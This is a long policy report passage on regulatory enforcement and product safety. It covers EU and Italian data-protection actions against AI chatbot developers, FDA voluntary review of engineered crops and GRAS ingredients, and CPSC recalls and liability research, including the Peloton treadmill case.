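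The DPC's questions did not settle whether Google had built the model lawfully. On 15 June 2023 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Google asking for any impact assessments of Bard or of PaLM 2, the language model behind it (ICO, 2023). Fifteen months later, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google was required to assess the risks before it used Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, and whether it had done so (DPC, *Data Protection Commission launches inquiry into Google AI model*, 2024). By then Google had replaced PaLM 2 with newer models.

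Meta approached the DPC earlier in the process, and its delay was much longer. In March 2024 it told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Users would have had until 26 June to object, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. The DPC raised several concerns, with support from Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, and Meta paused the plan in mid-June.

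The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models. The opinion, issued in December 2024, set general criteria and did not rule on Meta's plan. Under it, a developer may train on personal data without consent if the developer has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue that interest, and does not override people's rights. The board added that an authority could order the deletion of a model trained unlawfully.

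Meta revised its plan and began training on 27 May 2025, more than eleven months after the pause. According to the DPC (2025), Meta gave users longer notice, made its objection form simpler and available inside the apps, and kept the form open for over a year. It also updated its impact assessment and its measures for removing identifying details from the data, and had to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

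A German consumer organisation tried to stop Meta's AI training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction on 23 May, four days before the training began (REVERA's *Meta Begins Using EU Users’ Public Data for AI Training*).

The long notice period mattered because, as the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains, developers cannot yet remove the influence of data that a model has already learned from, so an objection protects a person's posts only from future training. Without the pause, people would have had a few weeks to object before training began. But an objection form protects only people who notice it and fill it in.

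### Bans and court applications

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT four months after its launch. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

On 6 and 7 April OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the ban (Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). The Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April (Garante's *ChatGPT*, 2023). ChatGPT returned on 28 April (The Hill's *OpenAI*, 2023).

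By then OpenAI had published a notice explaining what data it trained on and telling people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, that they could opt out (Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* (2023)). Users could also keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI said it could not correct false information about people, so they should ask it to delete the information instead. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 13 and, if they were minors, that they had a parent's consent (Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023)). OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

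OpenAI could make most of these changes by editing web pages and adding forms. The Garante later accused it of not making two harder ones. It said OpenAI asked users their age but had no system to verify it, and had never run the information campaign in Italian media due by 15 May 2023. OpenAI contested both findings, and no court has decided who was right.

In August 2024 the DPC used, for the first time, an Irish law that lets it ask the High Court to suspend the use of personal data in urgent cases. X had been training Grok, the chatbot developed by its sister company xAI, on Europeans' public posts since May. At the hearing on 8 August, the judge remarked that X had accepted the need for extra protections but had not introduced them until months after the training began, and then not for all users at once (DPC's *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to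 X’s AI tool* (2024)).

Days after Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court in 2024, X agreed to stop using EU users' posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August to train its AI tool (The Irish Times, *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool*, 2024). On 4 September it made that commitment permanent and agreed to delete the data (The Journal, 2024).

The promise covered one batch of posts, and the DPC did not win a general ban on training with Europeans' data. The court case did not resolve the wider dispute, and in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

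The Garante's ban on DeepSeek got much less from the developer. In January 2025, as the Chinese company's chatbot became popular worldwide, the authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante banned it from processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but DeepSeek announced no changes to satisfy the Garante.

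### Fines that developers did not pay

The Garante fined OpenAI €15m in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not told people enough about it (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month information campaign on television and radio, in newspapers and online.

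OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full amount, which it did that May. The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

The case depended on which authority had the right to decide it. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no office in the EU, so any national authority could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised it as the company's European base and took the lead on its cross-border cases. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should have passed the whole case to the Irish authority.

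The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that OpenAI created the subsidiary four days after the data breach. The court made no finding about its motives, and the company may have planned the move earlier. Other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no steps after the annulment. The Garante has removed its decision from its website for now (Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024)).

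Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That summary leaves out Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The Garante banned Luka from processing Italians' data in February 2023, partly because Replika did not check users' ages, and fined it €5m in 2025. It is not publicly known whether Luka paid. Luka had added age checks before the fine, but the authority found them inadequate. The ban therefore seems to have led to more change at Luka than the fine did.

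Clearview AI, another American company, built a facial-recognition search engine from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90m in total between 2022 and 2024. France added €5.2m in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying its first decision. Clearview says that it has no customers or offices in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It is not known to have paid any of these fines.

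### Why business in Europe matters

An authority can threaten a company only with losses it can impose. If nobody can collect Clearview's €90m in fines, the expected penalty is close to zero, however large the fines are. Google, Meta and X have European headquarters in Ireland and advertisers and users across the EU, so an order there could cost them far more than a fine.

OpenAI had no European office when the Garante banned ChatGPT, but it had European users and had started selling subscriptions. It later complained that the €15m fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the relevant period, which would put that revenue below €1m. Losing Italy alone therefore cost OpenAI little. It probably had more to fear from other countries copying the ban, and in April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate national action on ChatGPT.

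A European office also gives a company legal advantages. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary brought it under one authority's jurisdiction but freed it from another's fine. A company with no European base can face action from every national authority, although it may ignore them all. The Garante has had the same problem with smaller companies. The Garante (2026) reports that it ordered a British Virgin Islands company to stop processing personal data through Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of people.

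Authorities can sometimes work through companies that do business in Europe. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred user data to China. Removing an app from their stores would make it much harder to get, but would not force the developer to change how it handles data.

Revenue does not explain everything, though. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 on the advice of the country's privacy regulator, and restored them in April after revising its privacy policy. It had earlier denied that Italian regulators had any authority over it. Perhaps it valued the Korean market more, or found a request to fix specific problems easier to accept than a ban. Clearview also made concessions at home. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling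 its database to most private companies across the United States.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress real women and children in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children.

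X and xAI say they noticed the problem on 28 December. They blocked such requests to Grok's public account on X on 8 January 2026, and on Grok's other versions on 14 January. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 15 January, and the European Commission's also came after these first blocks, so neither could have caused them. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled around the new year. By 13–14 January the share was close to 10%.

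The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the companies responded to the commissioner's preliminary findings and five recommendations. The companies rejected the findings but listed further measures, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of children. They accepted four recommendations, including an annual audit by an independent outsider, but refused the fifth, which was to suspend the image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked.

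Canada's privacy commissioner could not force the companies behind Grok to accept the advice, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The case is a fairly clear example of advice given after launch. The companies agreed to paperwork, monitoring and audits, but would not give up the product.

It is uncertain how much safer the tool became. X told the commissioner that its changes had roughly halved Grok's violations involving unwanted sexual content, but did not give the original number, and xAI gave no figures for its separate app. The commissioner concluded that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still available. In July the British MP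 Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

The regulators with stronger powers have been slower. The British and Irish data-protection authorities opened formal investigations in February (ICO (2026); DPC's *Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X (XIUC)* (2026)), and neither had announced a decision by early December.

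The companies' own assessments had given little warning. xAI's privacy assessment rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not separately consider Grok's public account, where most of the trouble occurred. X's assessment did not cover its newer image model until March 2026. None of the three annual risk reports X had published under the EU's Digital Services Act mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Prior consultation, which depends on a company's own view of its risks, could easily have missed this launch.

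### Did anyone change a model?

Most of the changes, such as notices and age questions, affected the service around the model rather than the model itself. Filters can block a harmful answer or image that the model may still be able to produce. Opt-outs affect only future training, and only for people who use them. X promised to delete a batch of posts, but the published terms did not require it to retrain or delete any version of Grok already trained on them.

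Canada's three-year investigation of ChatGPT found the best evidence of a deeper change. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's May 2026 *Backgrounder* says that OpenAI now uses a tool to find and mask personal details, such as names and phone numbers, in its training data. OpenAI trained its current models on the filtered data and has retired the early models, which it had trained in breach of Canadian privacy law.

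It is hard to tell how much the investigation contributed to these changes. OpenAI routinely retires old models as it releases better ones, and would have retired these anyway. The investigation is more likely to have prompted the filter, since a developer has less commercial reason to mask names in its data, but OpenAI was facing privacy complaints in many countries at once, which could also explain it.

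The Canadian regulators disagreed on whether the changes were enough. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved because OpenAI never obtained the consent their laws require for the data it had copied from the internet, and filtering only reduces that breach.

European authorities could go further under the board's 2024 opinion, but none is publicly known to have ordered a developer to delete a large language model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a smaller company that ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A frontier developer would fight such an order much harder, because it could lose a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

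### What a few cases can show

The timing is good evidence that authorities can delay a product or take it off the market. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only in Italy after an Italian order, and X gave up the disputed data within days of the court application. Neither company had another obvious reason to act when and where it did.

The cases provide much less evidence about which tool works best, because authorities did not choose their tools at random. The Irish authority could question Google and Meta before they acted because both had told it their plans. It went to court against X, which had already started training. Authorities fined Clearview, which denied being subject to European law. Google's quick response to questions therefore does not show that questions work better than fines, since Google might also have responded to a fine and Clearview would probably have ignored questions.

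As in the Facebook Dating case, Google and Meta knew that the DPC could order them to stop. The DPC says that "a number of companies" improved their protections before launching AI products in the EU. The public cannot check the cases it does not name, though these might include the greatest successes of private advice.

Meta's training plan allows a closer comparison, because the company paused it in Britain and the EU at the same time. It resumed the plan in Britain in September 2024, about eight months earlier than in the EU, after talking with the British authority and simplifying its objection form. People in the EU had longer to object, and the DPC obtained further changes. But British law no longer follows every decision of the European board, and the two authorities asked for different things, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either authority's approach.

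The authorities mostly recorded what companies had installed, such as a form, a notice or a filter, and seldom tested what it achieved. One of the few such tests, AI Forensics' sampling of Grok's images, came from a nonprofit. Researchers could run a similar test on chatbots by asking each model for private details about the same group of people before and after an authority intervened, both inside and outside its jurisdiction.

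## What does voluntary review before sale achieve for food?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run two voluntary review programs for new foods since the 1990s. Developers of genetically engineered crops seem to use theirs almost always, while companies that put new ingredients into food often skip theirs. Because the FDA runs both programs under the same food law, comparing them helps show when firms will accept a review they can refuse.

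### Consultation on engineered crops

A company needs FDA approval to use a new food additive, but usually not to sell food from a genetically engineered plant. In 1992 the FDA decided that most such food was similar enough to food from ordinary crops to have the same legal status. It kept the right to treat a crop as an additive if the crop might be harmful, and it invited developers to consult it before selling.

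A developer can first ask the FDA which safety data it will want. The developer then runs its own tests, comparing the new plant's allergens, toxins and nutrients with those of the conventional crop, and sends the FDA a summary. A team that includes a toxicologist, a molecular biologist and a nutritionist reviews the summary and may ask for more. If the team is satisfied, the FDA writes that it has no further questions and reminds the developer of its continuing legal responsibility for the food, as described in FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*. The process generally took 18 months to three years, according to *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

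The FDA completed its first consultation in 1994 and had evaluated 50 foods by April 2002. The total had reached 184 by April 2019, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019). That is an average of about seven a year since 1994.

The evidence that developers rarely skip consultation comes from the FDA itself. When it announced plans for a mandatory system, the FDA believed that developers had consulted it about every engineered food then on the market, and it now says that they "routinely participate". The FDA could miss a product that nobody told it about, but engineered crops are hard to hide. The Department of Agriculture oversees field trials and decides when a crop can leave its control, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulates crops that produce their own pesticides. A developer that avoided the FDA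 would still leave records with at least one of these agencies, so the FDA's belief is plausible.

FDA officials told GAO that companies had always supplied missing data when asked. In two cases involving tomatoes, the companies improved their evidence but did not change the plants. One had used an unreliable method to measure tomatine, a natural toxin in tomatoes, and switched to a better one after officials objected. The other had assumed that it inserted only one particular segment of DNA. When the FDA asked for proof, the company's tests revealed extra DNA, and it did more work to check for unintended effects.

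*Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, by Gurian-Sherman for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, examined 14 of 53 consultation files and found less cooperation. The FDA had asked for more data in six of them, and in three of those six the developer did not provide it. Monsanto, for example, had no nutritional data on one type of corn's leaves and stalks, which farmers feed to cattle. The FDA told the company that it could not answer questions about that part of the plant, but took no further action. In another case, the developer replied that the figures the FDA wanted would not help.

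The group was campaigning for mandatory approval, and the missing data concerned nutrition rather than poisons. Gurian-Sherman also thought that the engineered crops then on sale appeared safe. Still, the files show that a developer can take part in a review and ignore some of the advice. In three of the 14 cases, they also contained obvious errors that the FDA had missed. GAO found that officials worked from companies' summaries without looking at the raw data, and recommended random checks of that data.

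In January 2001 the FDA (2001) proposed a rule that would have required developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling an engineered food. Many of the industry and consumer representatives GAO later interviewed supported the idea. But GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) reports that the FDA had not finished the rule by July 2008, and that officials said it might no longer be necessary because voluntary consultation was working well. Consultation is still voluntary.

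### Why crop developers keep asking

A developer that skips consultation risks a dispute with the FDA later. If officials decide that the crop contains an unapproved additive, selling the food is illegal, and the developer may already have sold seed to thousands of farmers.

Consultation may also help developers in court. Cochran's law review article *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* describes a completed consultation as a credential showing that the developer met the "prevailing standard of care". Under a negligence rule, that could lower the developer's chance of having to pay damages. The free-market think tank CEI, which opposed the 2001 proposal, argued that legal liability and brand reputation already gave companies reason to sell only safe products. If so, the safety of crops is partly due to those pressures rather than to the review.

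Losing foreign buyers can cost more than a fine. In August 2006 the Department of Agriculture announced that traces of an unauthorised genetically engineered rice had got into ordinary supplies. Several countries refused American rice, which put a $1.3bn export market at risk, although GAO reported no evidence that the rice had harmed anyone. A rice industry representative told GAO that earlier notice to the FDA would have reduced the losses. A developer that wants to sell in Europe also needs approval there, so it has to produce much of the safety data even if it skips voluntary review in America.

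The industry accepts the burden of voluntary review. Biotechnology companies wanted FDA oversight in the early 1990s because they needed public confidence, and their trade association said its members did not find the FDA's requests for information unduly burdensome (BIO, 2017).

### Ingredients that companies declare safe themselves

In 1958 Congress required approval for new food additives but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). The exemption let companies keep using familiar ingredients without a long review. Companies have since used it for new ingredients too.

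A company can decide for itself that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS) and start selling it without telling the FDA. The law requires evidence of safety that is public, generally accepted by experts, and as strong as the evidence needed to approve a food additive. But if the company tells nobody, nothing prompts officials to check whether the evidence meets that standard.

Since 1998, companies have been able to send the FDA a voluntary notice explaining why they consider an ingredient safe. The FDA may reply that it has no questions or that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for that conclusion. A company can also ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice, and so avoid an unfavourable finding if it learns that officials have doubts. It can then keep selling the ingredient if it still considers it safe, unless the FDA takes separate action. Some companies have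 kept selling ingredients this way, and the FDA gives this as one reason for changing the system, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

The FDA's economists published the fullest figures in August 2026, in FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*.

| What they counted | Number | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Notices for human food, 1998 to March 2025 | 1,234 | FDA records |
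| FDA had no questions | 924 | FDA records |
| Company asked the FDA to stop | 203 | FDA records |
| FDA found an insufficient basis | 17 | FDA records |
| Still under evaluation | 90 | FDA records |
| Human-food ingredients in use without notice | About 1,000 | 2011 study using industry interviews and public documents |
| Human and animal ingredients in use without notice | 1,000 to 3,000 | FDA assumption, with the 2011 figure as the minimum |

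Companies withdrew more than one in six of the human-food notices that the FDA had finished work on. Withdrawals outnumbered unfavourable findings by about 12 to one. The FDA's figures do not show why companies withdrew. Some may have planned to return with better evidence, so we cannot assume that all 203 cases involved unsafe ingredients.

The number of undeclared ingredients is much less certain. The FDA's main estimate is 2,000. It adds the 75 notices for animal food to the 1,234 in the table, which implies that companies have notified it of roughly 40% of the total. The share would be 57% with 1,000 undeclared ingredients and 30% with 3,000. These estimates leave out about 1,740 flavourings that a trade association's own experts have judged to be GRAS.

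Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026) recounts that in 2022 the FDA received about 400 reports of adverse reactions linked to tara flour, an ingredient for which it had never received a GRAS notice. A notice might have led officials to question the evidence for the flour's safety before anyone fell ill. It might also have changed nothing, because a company could have sold the flour during the review.

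### The plan to close the route

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to introduce GRAS ingredients without notifying the agency. The FDA published its proposal on 11 August 2026 and is taking comments until 9 December. Even if it finished the rule the day after comments close, companies would not have to comply until August 2028.

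The FDA's proposal would require companies to notify it about an ingredient, but not to get its approval. A company could still sell the ingredient before sending the notice or while the FDA was evaluating it (Henderson, 2026, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*). A company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer meet the requirement. One that received an unfavourable finding would still meet it, but officials could use the finding to decide whether to act against the product.

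For ingredients already on sale, companies could send a short form giving little more than the substance and its uses. The FDA would publish the form without first checking whether the ingredient was safe. Writing for Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) object in *A Regulatory Mirage* that this would leave the roughly 1,000 existing undeclared substances without a proper safety assessment. Ronholm also says the proposal contains no real enforcement against companies that fail to notify. The FDA says only that it would consider such failures when choosing which ingredients to investigate.

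The acting FDA commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said the proposal respected the limits of the agency's legal authority and that the FDA was working with Congress on further options, Packaging Dive reported. Lawyers still expect a court challenge, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?*. The FDA estimates that the rule would cost about $10.5m a year but could not estimate the benefit, because it lacks data on how much illness undeclared ingredients cause. Officials would know more about the food supply under the rule, but nobody knows how much safer food would be.

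### When voluntary review covers a market

The FDA can act against unapproved additives in both crops and ingredients, so this power alone cannot explain why participation differs between them. The chance that anyone will notice a product probably explains more.

Suppose an engineered crop and a new ingredient each have a flaw that would be cheap to fix before sale but would cost the company $50m if the FDA found it afterwards. The FDA has an 80% chance of finding the flaw in the crop, because other agencies already know about the plant, but only a 2% chance of finding the one in the ingredient. Skipping review would therefore cost, on average, $40m for the crop developer and $1m for the ingredient maker. If review costs $5m, only the crop developer has a financial reason to ask for it.

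Buyers can change this calculation. Crop developers depend on grain traders and foreign governments that may refuse a whole shipment, but many food companies have evidently been willing to use ingredients with no FDA notice. Filing a notice can even create a risk, since an unfavourable reply becomes public. Voluntary review is therefore most likely to cover a market if outsiders can easily see which products have not been reviewed, buyers or courts hold that against the seller, and the review is less of a burden than the trouble it prevents.

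Two programmes are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Engineered food was also controversial from the start, so its makers had more to gain from an official letter than the maker of a little-known thickener would. High participation does not prove safety either. Independent experts told GAO that the tests for engineered crops were adequate, but no comparison shows whether those crops would have been less safe without the FDA's review.

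### How far the lesson carries to frontier models

Frontier models meet the first condition once they are on the market, because a major launch is hard to miss. But only a few companies make them, so one refusal could leave the most dangerous model of the year untested, whereas one ingredient maker's refusal barely affects the FDA's coverage. Officials can also press each AI company directly, as they did OpenAI over GPT-5.6, so high participation in AI testing may reflect that pressure rather than the review's appeal to companies.

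Crop developers could also spend up to three years in consultation, while American officials get at most 30 days with a frontier model. A crop's engineered trait stays much the same from one season to the next, so the FDA's letter remains useful. An AI developer can alter a model or its filters within days, so a test result may soon be out of date.

The FDA can reach a clear conclusion because scientists broadly agree on how to test an engineered crop. They compare it with the ordinary version and look for known kinds of harm. A new frontier model has no ordinary version with a long record of safe use, and a failed attempt to break its safeguards is weak evidence that they will hold, as UK AISI's launch-day progress against Fable 5 showed.

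AI testing is stronger than crop consultation in one respect. CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests on the models, while the FDA has relied mainly on developers' summaries.

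## Do recalls, penalties and lawsuits make products safer?

Treadmills, toasters and most other consumer goods go on sale in the United States without government approval. If one proves dangerous, regulators can press for a recall or a penalty, and injured people can sue. These measures get products off the market, but there is less evidence that they lead companies to make safer ones. The strongest studies of enforcement are of workplaces.

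### How a recall comes about

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees about 15,000 types of product, according to Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill*. Some must meet safety standards, and makers of children's products must have them tested by a laboratory. But a company can start selling a new treadmill without telling the agency.

Federal law relies instead on a duty to report. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard has to tell the CPSC within 24 hours. If it isn't sure, it normally has ten working days to investigate. Unlike most of California's reporting rules for frontier models, the duty applies even if the defect has hurt nobody.

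The company and the agency then usually negotiate the recall, including whether owners get a repair, a replacement or a refund. If the company is ready to start within 20 working days, it can use a "Fast Track" programme, in which CPSC staff make no formal finding that the product is hazardous. Avoiding that finding could help the company in later lawsuits, which gives it a reason to act quickly.

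If a company refuses to recall a product, the CPSC has to bring a case to force it, which can take years. The agency can warn the public in the meantime, but section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act normally gives the company a chance to comment first, and the agency has to publish those comments or a summary with its warning.

### The Peloton Tread+

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects under the back of the machine.

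| Date | What happened | Peloton's response |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2018** | First reports of people and objects pulled under | Did not report to the CPSC immediately |
| **March 2021** | CPSC began investigating a child's death | Had made the death public itself |
| **17 April 2021** | CPSC told families with children to stop using the treadmill | Called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" |
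| **5 May 2021** | CPSC and Peloton announced a recall | Stopped sales, offered full refunds and apologised |
| **5 January 2023** | CPSC announced a $19.065m penalty | Agreed to pay and to improve its compliance |

Peloton knew of more than 150 incidents, including a death and 13 injuries, by the time it reported the hazard, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). The agency first asked privately for a recall, and Peloton refused. Officials then spent a week negotiating the wording of the public warning with Peloton, according to a Washington Post report cited in Engadget's *Peloton opposes US demand for Tread+ recall following child injuries*. William Wallace of Consumer Reports complained that there was "little the agency can do about it right now beyond alerting the public".

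But alerting the public seems to have worked. Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, responded that the company had "no intention" of recalling the treadmill, so it was probably not already planning a recall. Its shares fell 10% on the next trading day, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called for a recall (Wahba, 2021, *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up*). Eighteen days after the warning, Foley apologised for resisting.

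The warning may not fully explain why Peloton recalled the treadmill. The CPSC could have sued, and its count of known incidents rose from 39 to more than 70 before the recall. Peloton also had less to lose from a recall than many companies would, because bikes brought in about 90% of its revenue. Defending a treadmill that had killed a child could have damaged the bike business.

Peloton's shares closed 15% lower on the day it gave in and recalled its treadmills, a bigger fall than after the warning (Wahba, 2021, *Peloton shares tank after it decides to recall treadmills*). A day later the company said the recall would reduce that quarter's sales by about $165m (Gurman, 2021, *Peloton reveals the cost of its treadmill recall*).

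The penalty came 20 months after the recall, so it could have prompted the recall only if Peloton expected a penalty and was trying to reduce it. The total of $19.065m was about an eighth of the sales Peloton had expected to lose in one quarter. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) says $16.025m was for late reporting, the most the law allowed. The remaining $3.04m was for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall, or $80,000 each.

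Even the maximum penalty may not be enough to make a company report on time. If a recall would cost a company $100m and it earns 10% a year on its money, delaying the recall for two years is worth about $17m, slightly more than the maximum penalty Peloton faced for late reporting. A company that delays also risks more injuries and lawsuits, but it may never have to pay the penalty.

Peloton behaved differently the next time. In May 2023 it recalled the seat posts on its exercise bikes after 35 reports of the problem among 2.4 million bikes sold, according to Fortune (2023). The penalty settlement four months earlier had required stronger internal controls. But Peloton also had new managers by then, and a replacement seat post costs far less than refunding a treadmill. The recall is therefore only modest evidence that enforcement led the company to act sooner.

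### Do recalls cost companies enough?

A recall deters careless design only if the company expects it to cost more than careful design would. Economists have tried to estimate this cost from share prices. If a company's shares fall further than usual on news of a recall, the extra fall is roughly what investors expect the recall to cost the company, including lost sales and damage to its reputation.

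Jarrell and Peltzman argued in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) that recalls are very costly to manufacturers. The version they presented at the FTC's *Consumer Protection Conference* in 1984 covered 32 drug recalls between 1974 and 1982. The manufacturers lost an average of 6.1% of their market value over two weeks, about twelve times the estimated direct cost of the recalls. Across 116 recalls by the three big American carmakers between 1967 and 1981, the average loss was 1.6%. Competitors lost about 1% in both industries, which puzzled Jarrell and Peltzman because a rival's recall might be expected to bring them customers.

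The result for cars has not held up well. Carmakers announce recalls so often that the effect of one can overlap with the effect of the next. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalysed the car data for 1975 to 1981 and kept only recalls well separated from others. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis by Stephan (2018), reports that this left 29 recalls with an average loss of 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of 29 could easily miss a moderate loss, but Stephan also found no effect in 201 recalls from 1980 to 2016, each involving at least 250,000 vehicles.

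Car recalls may cost a company money even if its share price barely moves when one occurs, because investors may already have allowed for a certain number each year. But a manager who watched the share price would see little reason to prevent one.

*The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) takes the manager's perspective, examining 91 major car recalls that the Wall Street Journal had not foreshadowed. Shares fell by an average of 0.64% over the day before and the day of the announcement, then more than recovered about a week later. The loss was significant in only one of four two-year periods, 1977–78, when the traffic safety agency was enforcing the recall law vigorously and carmakers recalled more cars than they built. Shares rose in about 40% of cases.

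They then estimated whether selling an unsafe car would have been profitable, using figures from the Ford Pinto, whose fuel-tank defect led to a recall of 1.5 million cars in 1978. Ford had brought the Pinto to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43.

| Estimate, in 1981 dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the fuel tank | $16.5m | $34.5m |
| Earned by launching earlier | $12.4m | $20.1m |
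| Lost in lawsuits | $23.6m | $33.6m |
| **Gain before any recall** | **$5.3m** | **$21.0m** |
| Direct cost of a recall | $33.8m | $150.8m |
| **Chance of recall that wipes out the gain** | **16%** | **14%** |

On these figures, the company would have been better off selling the defective car if it faced only lawsuits. A recall would have cost it much more than it gained, but the threat of one would have outweighed the gain only if a recall was reasonably likely. Bromiley and Marcus cite a consumer group's count in which manufacturers recalled 11% of the American vehicles and equipment that the government asked them to recall between 1981 and 1987. The chance that a given defect led to a recall should have been lower still, since the government first had to find it.

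The 11% may be too pessimistic, because carmakers often recall vehicles before anyone asks, and the formal requests probably included the most disputed cases. The legal costs are also rough guesses. Still, the example shows why a regulator with a fixed budget might do better to make recalls more likely than to make them more expensive. In principle, doubling the cost of a recall would deter as much as doubling its likelihood, but a carmaker that expects to avoid a recall may give little thought to its cost.

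All these studies measure what recalls cost shareholders. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note in a review that scholars have historically concentrated on the damage to companies, and fewer have asked whether companies learn from recalls. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer later recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable.

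This is closer to a measure of safety than a share price is, but the recalls were not randomly assigned. A smaller recall would often follow an unusually large one even if the company had learned nothing. Repairing the recalled cars could also reduce injuries without any improvement in new designs.

### Do lawsuits make products safer?

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whose model of liability appeared earlier, doubt that lawsuits add much for widely sold products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argue that a company selling to millions of people already has to worry about regulators and losing customers. Most victims also have some insurance, so damages add less compensation than they seem to. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these limited benefits against legal costs, which can exceed the money victims receive. Studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine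 had not shown that liability made these products safer.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argue that a few inconclusive studies cannot show that lawsuits have no effect, and that customers and regulators both miss dangers. They also think the law should let an injured person hold a company to account for wronging them, which accident rates do not measure.

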